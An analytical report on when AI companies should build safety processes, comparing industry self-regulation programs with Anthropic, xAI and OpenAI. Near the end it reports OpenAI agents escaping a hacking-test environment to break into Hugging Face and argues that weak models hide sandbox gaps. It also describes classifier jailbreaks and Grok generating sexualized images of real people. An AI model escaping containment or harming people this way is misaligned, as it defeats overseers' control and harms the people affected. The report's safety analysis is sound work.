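According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. American chemical makers had this reputation in the 1980s, especially after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

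In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices, including emergency planning and pollution prevention. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association didn't require outside checks. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

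King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

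Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method could only detect changes at the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data therefore provide no evidence that membership sped up improvement and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

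Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so Responsible Care might look like a success without a comparison to non-members. That comparison makes the program look ineffective, but it doesn't rule out a benefit to the industry as a whole. King and Lenox suggested that the program may have helped by turning public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

The study covered only emissions, so members may have improved in other ways, such as preventing accidents. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Still, the result fits King and Lenox's explanation that membership worked as a kind of insurance. A company could point to the program if something went wrong, and outsiders had trouble telling which members were making an effort. Safety frameworks could have the same effect. If Hollin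 copies a leading company's framework almost word for word, a hospital can't tell from the two documents which company follows its own.

### Workplaces with outside auditors

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It specified procedures rather than results, but a company that wanted a certificate had to let an outside auditor examine its workplace.

In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification companies' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certification also seemed to reduce their injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

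This is good evidence against the idea that formal safety systems are always theater. It doesn't isolate the effect of the auditors, because companies that wanted a certificate may have been planning other improvements anyway. Injuries are also common enough that a factory manager can see within a year whether a new procedure is helping. Hollin's dosing errors are that common too, but thefts of model weights aren't, so a customer would learn less from a certificate for weight security than from one for handling medication errors.

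### Reviews that can shut down a reactor

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because they believed one more accident could ruin them all. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that membership is voluntary, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

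In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), former nuclear executive Mike Wallace described how INPO puts pressure on a weak plant. INPO's experts and staff from other utilities inspect the plant together and brief the chief executive. If the problems continue, INPO goes to the company's board. This pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown, and INPO's rating affects what the plant pays for insurance. The reports are confidential, so a utility has more to fear from its peers, directors and insurers than from bad publicity.

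INPO can also report plants to the government. King and Lenox note that it has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They think this threat helps explain why INPO worked and Responsible Care didn't.

INPO had less authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power and demanding more accountability. A weak process can therefore improve if the people who control it want it to.

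Wallace reports that a typical plant ran at 63% of its capacity in the 1980s and 91% about 30 years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These are large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison would also have made Responsible Care look good. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. Regulation and training also changed after Three Mile Island, so the improvements can't all be credited to INPO.

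The industry was also unusual because it had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. AI companies compete intensely and have less reason to help one another improve.

INPO is now struggling to recruit start-ups, which are in much the same position as sub-frontier developers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, told Camacho that it was "too early for us to fully commit", because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. This is a reasonable objection to some of INPO's requirements, which developed around large conventional plants, but a weaker reason to avoid outside review altogether, since a start-up with little experience probably has the most to learn from it.

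### How AI companies score

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in older safety-critical industries and covered how companies find, analyze and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored only 52%.

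SaferAI cautioned that AI risk management is a young field, so low scores are partly to be expected. It also scored documents, so a company could score 35% while ignoring its framework, or 8% despite having excellent testers it never wrote about. Hollin could probably beat every leading company on this test within a few weeks by copying the best parts of each framework, without becoming any safer.

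*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies did. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided eight commitments from the 2023 pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

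All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Google and Inflection identified a trust and safety team and gave enough evidence that it had adequate resources or authority. Eleven scored zero on securing their model weights.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on the promise to label AI-generated audio and images. But half of them didn't make audio or image models, so they could get full marks with nothing to label. The eight that did averaged 84%. A company can likewise pass weapons tests just because its models are weak.

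The original pledge had a similar weakness because it covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. A company behind the frontier could have signed it and taken on almost no obligations. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

The scores depend on published evidence, so they may miss promises that companies kept without saying so, especially promises about security. The promises were also vague, and the two researchers who scored every answer separately initially disagreed on about a quarter of them. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues criticized the White House for not creating a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what the companies had done.

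Bengio and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow them, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and standardized external audits don't exist. Most frameworks also lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that companies in aviation and nuclear power use. So it would be premature to call the frameworks theater, but the companies haven't shown that the frameworks work.

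### Does starting early cause theater?

The four programs differ in when they began and who checked them. The table is a rough comparison, because the researchers measured very different things.

| Program | Did a disaster prompt it? | Who checks | What happens to a company that falls short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to the late 1990s | Yes | The company itself | Gentle pressure from other members | No faster improvement than non-members |
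| OHSAS 18001 | No single disaster | Outside auditors | It can lose its certificate | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| INPO | Yes | INPO staff and other utilities | Pressure from its board, insurers and regulator | Large improvement, with no comparison group |
| White House pledges | No | Nobody | Nothing | Public evidence for 53% of what companies promised |

The chemical makers and the nuclear utilities both acted after a disaster, but only the utilities achieved much. The chemical makers' program, Responsible Care, became at least partly symbolic even though they had waited for proof of danger. The programs with better results had outsiders who could examine a company's work and penalize the company. Four programs in such different industries can't settle the question, but they suggest that outside checks matter more than timing.

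The pledges provide a little more evidence about timing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, so signing early was not associated with doing less. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already suited the pledge better.

Building a safety process early makes compliance theater more likely, because the company gets no feedback on whether the process works. A factory manager with a bad safety procedure sees injuries. But a weak model scores near zero on both good and bad tests of hacking ability, so nobody has a reason to fix the bad ones. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and a company can make the same mistake.

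Whether an early process becomes theater also depends on why the company started it. If Hollin appoints a safety officer because its agent has ordered wrong doses, she has real errors to work on from the first week. If it instead appoints her because hospitals ask for a safety policy before they sign, a well-written policy is all the sales team needs, and she could end up doing nothing beyond writing it.

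Processes introduced late can also become compliance theater. The manufacturer that Repenning and Sterman described imposed formal reviews on engineers who were already overloaded and who worked around them. So the best explanation is that theater comes from a lack of feedback, authority and outside checks. Starting early makes feedback scarcer, while starting late makes it harder to give anyone authority over a product that customers are waiting for.

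Hollin can get some feedback by starting with dosing errors and reports from nurses. For dangers its models can't yet produce, it should keep the process small and create the feedback artificially.

### Signs that a process works

A working safety process sometimes changes decisions. If Hollin's release committee has reviewed 20 versions of a product that handles medication and has never asked for another test, delayed a hospital or sent a report back, its members probably aren't looking very hard. But a committee that knows it is being judged this way can delay a minor update by a day to look tough, so it is better to ask what evidence led to each change and what the company gave up to make it. A change that upset the sales team is stronger evidence that the process works than one nobody noticed.

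The staff should also know how often they miss things. Every few months, someone outside the team could plant ten faults in a test version of the agent and count how many the testers find. A team that finds only four learns that it is missing many faults. Even a team that finds all ten shouldn't be too confident, since a team that normally misses a quarter of such faults would still find all ten about one time in 18. A team doing theater usually doesn't know its miss rate because nobody has tried to measure it. A week of planted errors would show how many the pharmacists who approve orders in two seconds miss.

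Hollin should drop procedures that no longer serve a purpose. Safety work is much easier to add than to remove, so a list of the tests and reports Hollin has dropped, with the reasons, is good evidence that someone is asking what each one is for. Hollin could require its testers to review every recurring task once a year and redesign or drop any that hasn't found a problem, caught a planted fault or informed a decision.

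Bad news should reach someone the safety team's boss doesn't control. At a nuclear plant, this can be the board or an insurer. Hollin could write into its contracts that hospitals receive the outside evaluator's full report and may suspend payment until Hollin fixes a serious fault. This would be easy to arrange while the company has three customers, and the hospitals would have the expertise and the motive to read the report.

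Hollin's testers can also use the stronger downloadable models they can practice on to check whether its hacking test works. If a model that other researchers have shown to be good at breaking into computers scores near zero, the test isn't measuring hacking, and the scores of Hollin's own models are meaningless. The testers would then have to fix the test or stop running it.

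## What the records of AI firms show

Three AI companies have records long enough to compare. Anthropic began preparing for dangerous models well before it had one, xAI began later, and OpenAI began early but still had serious incidents in 2026.

These three histories are weak evidence. The companies differ in leadership, money and staff turnover as well as in when they started, and any of these differences could explain what happened. The evidence is also partial, since most of what the public knows about Anthropic's preparations comes from Anthropic, and much of the evidence about xAI comes from people who have left, one of whom is suing it. Only xAI, which started from nothing in 2023 and had to catch up, spent much of this period in a position like Hollin's.

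### Twenty months from policy to safeguards

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its models were too weak to need the policy's ASL-3 safeguards, but the company promised to have them ready before it trained or released a model that needed them, and to pause if it couldn't.

Anthropic reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that about 8% of its employees worked on security or something close to it by May 2024. The security team was replacing permanent access to model weights with temporary access that a colleague had to approve. The team spent a lot of time with researchers to keep the controls from slowing them down. Anthropic said staff accepted the two-person rule readily because they were already used to reviewing one another's work.

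Testing also took a lot of work. Sets of questions were quick to write, but human trials took much longer, and realistic computer environments for agents required some of the most engineering. A separate team looked for weaknesses in the tests and said the tests might have missed some of what Claude 3 Opus could do. Anthropic also set up an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, which a company of any size could copy. Anthropic said strong backing from executives had been essential because the work competed with other priorities.

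Some early rules turned out badly. Anthropic lists its changes at the end of the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had promised to retest its best model every three months, but changed the interval to six months in October 2024 because testers had too little time to improve the tests. It had also planned to require ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't call for such strong safeguards. It dropped a promise to protect its weaker models against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, because those models weren't yet dangerous.

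Anthropic corrected these mistakes seven months before it activated ASL-3, when their main effect had been wasted staff time. People who favor waiting would have predicted such mistakes, but a company that wrote its first rules in early 2025 could have made the same ones with a dangerous model nearly finished. It could also have avoided most of them by copying Anthropic's corrected rules, as Hollin should.

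### Three months of clear warning

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that the model was far enough below the company's weapons threshold to need only the existing safeguards, but had improved on some related biology tasks. After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 safeguards even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to need a lot of refining. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the new safeguards in May 2025.

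Anthropic needed only three months, but much of the work was older than the decision. Anthropic had described the two-person rule in July 2023, and by May 2024 it was expanding its research on classifiers, the separate AI models that now block dangerous questions and answers. It spent the three months finishing and launching safeguards that were already well under way, so the short period is weak evidence for waiting.

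The whole effort took 20 months, the same as the longer build time in Hollin's timing model. If Anthropic had started only after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and taken just as long, it would have finished in October 2026. It would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 by 17 months or break its promise. That is probably the worst case, because Anthropic's staff weren't racing a deadline for all of those 20 months and could have worked faster under pressure. Even so, it seems unlikely that they could have finished in the three months between the two releases.

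Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also practiced on a weaker model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It put the new classifiers on that model, which didn't need them, and paid outside hackers to get past them. This and other testing turned up a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. Because the classifiers are separate from the model they guard, much of what staff learned about them still applied when the model changed. Hollin could do the same with any filter that sits outside its model. It would learn less from practicing on refusals trained into the model itself, since it would have to train them again in the next one.

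The new safeguards included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to get caught. Anthropic called its first version of this limit preliminary, but said that building it had forced staff to work out how data left the company's systems, which made attacks easier to detect. Outside auditors had also suggested important improvements to the design. A company that starts late has less time to find and fix such gaps.

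The final weeks look less impressive, because Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that the safeguards had to stop on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. It had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now it left out all sophisticated insiders, including any employee who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to it. That may be right, but a company that couldn't meet the standard in time would also have changed it just before it took effect.

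The share of staff in security had meanwhile fallen to 5.2%, just inside the 5–10% that Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to need. The team may still have grown. If, for example, the company had gone from 500 people to 1,000, its security staff would have gone from 40 to 52. A company that plans its security team as a percentage of its staff should therefore decide whether that percentage applies to its current staff or to its staff after the next round of hiring.

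### What the early start achieved

In February 2026 Karnofsky judged the policy a partial success at making models resist jailbreaks for the most worrying uses. He thought its results on security were mixed and that it had done little to prepare the company for the levels above ASL-3.

This ranking matches how easily staff could tell whether they were succeeding. Anthropic can pay people to attack its classifiers and count how many get through. It has no similar count for security, where the effort went mostly into a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. For the higher levels, staff had no realistic plan to measure their progress against. An early start seems to have helped most where Anthropic had both a reachable goal and frequent feedback.

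Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the work on the policy that replaced this one, so he had a reason to find fault with it. His claim that the company had made little progress on its hardest goals is probably his most believable, because it reflects badly on his employer.

Anthropic rewrote the policy the same month and no longer promised to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Its main reason was that rivals with weaker safeguards would take the lead if it paused. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could cause the company enormous harm. The new policy kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards but moved protection against state-backed thieves into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

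Critics saw this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more sympathetic. They noted that the old policy had always contained an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the policy's second version, and they had never thought a pause was likely. But they thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

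Anthropic kept the safety measures it had already built, including the classifiers, the access controls, the anonymous reporting channel and the officer in charge of the policy. It dropped its commitments to pause and to build stronger security, neither of which had yet required much of the company. This may be because ASL-3 was the easier goal. Still, it suggests that a sub-frontier developer should put its early effort into small processes that run every week, and shouldn't count on a promise about a much later model to hold.

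The new policy still sets deadlines, as public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, because the company believes the old policy succeeded in pushing it to act. Anthropic also doesn't think every developer should copy its approach. In 2024 it hoped that outside testers would offer evaluations as a service to companies with fewer resources, and its current policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

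### xAI catches up

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI. The company began training its first Grok model about five months later. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, nearly two years after its founding.

By then xAI was close to the frontier. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described a report that listed Grok 4 with Claude 4 and GPT-4.5 among the new frontier systems. xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but outsiders had no way to answer his questions.

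That summer Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments on X, xAI's social network. Marks noted that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to insiders whose accounts heise online's *Media report* summarizes from the Washington Post. OpenAI and others had several dozen people doing similar work. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children and celebrities. The Post's own article, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a company that embraced sexual material to attract users and ignored internal warnings.

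In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs. Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Some users submitted photos of children. After some delay, xAI said it had updated Grok to block such images.

On December 30, as these requests were spreading, xAI updated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). The company said in it that having Grok on X let the public watch the model and helped xAI find and fix risks faster. The public did find this risk, but people could complain about an image only after Grok had posted it. Public feedback is therefore a poor substitute for testing when each failure harms someone.

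The framework had two numerical limits. Both were generous, and neither covered sexual images. Before releasing a model, xAI wanted it to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. If a model just met the first limit, someone who asked 20 forbidden questions, each with an independent one-in-20 chance of success, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

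### The departures and the reply

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the 12 founders, including Ba, had left by then and that the exact reasons were unclear. The general counsel and the chief financial officer had also left within the past year, so safety was probably not the only reason for the departures.

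Former xAI employees attributed the departures partly to safety concerns. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk said that some departures were part of a reorganization to make the company faster. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (*Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, Bloomberg, 2026). None of the company's four new divisions was for safety.

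Musk also answered the criticism. As Mowshowitz paraphrases him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he said that safety teams are powerless and fake and exist only to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI safety is everyone's job. LeCun makes a similar argument about jet engines. Musk has a point about powerless safety teams, since the chemical industry's Responsible Care program also reassured outsiders without a clear effect on emissions. But the head of a company decides how much power its safety team has. When staff warn managers about an abuse months before it happens and nothing changes, the remedy is to give those staff more authority.

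In a lawsuit, Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a different account of who was responsible. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba refused to allow it. Kim claims that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give a talk on safety to the company's leaders (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). xAI didn't immediately comment, and no court has ruled on these claims. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that a former xAI engineer who says the company wrongfully fired him told the New York City Council about Grok's risks in October 2026. The engineer was probably Kim, so this testimony shouldn't count as a second source.

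The former employees and Kim disagree about whether Musk or Ba was the obstacle, but in both accounts nobody with authority at the company was independent of the product. Ba ran research and safety, an arrangement the European code is meant to prevent.

### A better framework that is harder to check

In June 2026 xAI published a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which follows the terms of the European code.

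| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Names several public tests | Names none |
| Numerical limits | Two | None |
| Hacking | xAI's models are below a human professional, so it relies on refusals | Frontier models can already help attackers, so it adds filters and monitoring |
| Thieves to guard against | Motivated attackers not backed by a state | Also insiders and state-backed attackers |
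| Before release | Staff review test results | Risks must pass an evaluation |

xAI's new framework is better organized, covers more dangers, and requires models to pass an evaluation before public release. But outsiders can no longer tell what a model has to score, whereas the December version contained numbers, which made it easier to criticize. The new section on governance is also only a few lines long. xAI may have stricter limits in documents it doesn't publish.

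In December xAI saw no need for more than basic refusals on hacking, but by June it was treating hacking as a core risk. If building a defense against hackers takes longer than those six months, a company that waits for its own tests to show a risk will be late. xAI's owner, SpaceX, has since signed the White House accord, so it is due to have an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, though Musk called such teams fake in February.

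### Which failures could early process have prevented?

Most of xAI's known failures didn't require a frontier model. The judgments in this table are rough because outsiders don't know exactly what happened inside the company.

| Failure | Did it need a frontier model? | What might have stopped it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok praises Hitler | No | Trying provocative prompts before each update | Pressure to launch quickly |
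| Grok looks up Musk's opinions | No | Reading a sample of transcripts | Too few staff |
| Grok 4 launches without a safety report | No | An officer who can hold the launch | No independent authority |
| Grok undresses people in photos | No | Acting on the warnings from staff | Managers wanted more users |

The first two problems are the best evidence for building safety processes early. Two testers with a list of nasty prompts could plausibly have caught both within days, and a company with a much weaker chatbot could have had the same problems. xAI needed the kind of basic test suite that Hollin could put together in weeks, not virologists or heavily secured servers.

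The undressed photos are different because staff had already predicted this kind of abuse, and a larger evaluation team would mostly have repeated what managers had heard. A person with the power to switch off photo editing might have prevented most of the harm, but if the owner wants the feature, he can overrule or replace that person. Anthropic's executives backed its safety work, and xAI might have done badly even with the same processes and start date.

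Musk said in March 2026 that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. Disorder across the company could explain both its late start on safety and its failures. The research on start-ups suggests another explanation, that a company finds it hard to accept a safety officer after rewarding speed for its first two years. One company's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

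xAI's record does not show whether the most expensive preparations are worth making early. Nobody has reported that thieves took Grok's weights or that the model helped someone make a weapon. One could fairly conclude that xAI saved money by putting off heavy security, with no known harm as a result. But it saved very little by having only two or three people on safety.

### OpenAI's early team and its rogue agents

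OpenAI set up its preparedness team in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its policy. The team's first framework, from that December, listed hacking among the dangers to track. OpenAI had more money and staff than almost any other AI company, and nearly three years to improve the process. Its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI has since published accounts of other cases in which agents did things they shouldn't have.

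Building a safety process early is not enough if the process can't contain the model being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at the time. OpenAI had a process for measuring hacking ability, but its test environment didn't contain the agents. A company that tests for hacking will probably be the first to see its model hack, so it needs a secure test environment before the model becomes good at hacking.

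Practice on weak models may even have hidden the problem by producing false successes. A model that can't break into computers will stay inside an insecure test environment, so even dozens of tests without an escape don't show that the environment would contain a capable agent.

The early frameworks also focused much more on what customers might do with a released model than on what a company's own agents might do during testing or internal work. Companies could have foreseen this gap, since by 2025 METR was warning about dangers that arise before release. But a team that has spent years getting better at answering one question may be slow to notice that another has become more urgent.

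OpenAI's early work may still have helped, since nobody knows how many incidents its safety staff prevented. The company runs large numbers of some of the world's most capable agents, so it has more opportunities for failure than xAI or Hollin. It also looks worse because it has published its failures, while a company with no monitoring might have had similar incidents without noticing. Anthropic's long preparation didn't prevent every lapse either, since outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach its restricted Mythos model.

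The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month as the break-in, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI weakened a safety process it had built early, just as its agents were becoming dangerous, and the incidents are partly evidence of what happens when a company doesn't maintain such a process. If OpenAI is right, the incidents are stronger evidence that a company can have such a team and still miss a serious danger.

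Hollin can avoid OpenAI's mistake fairly cheaply. Its 2027 model can't test whether the company's sandbox is secure, so Hollin could hire a human hacker for a week, give her the same tools and permissions an agent would have during a hacking test, and ask her to break out of it.
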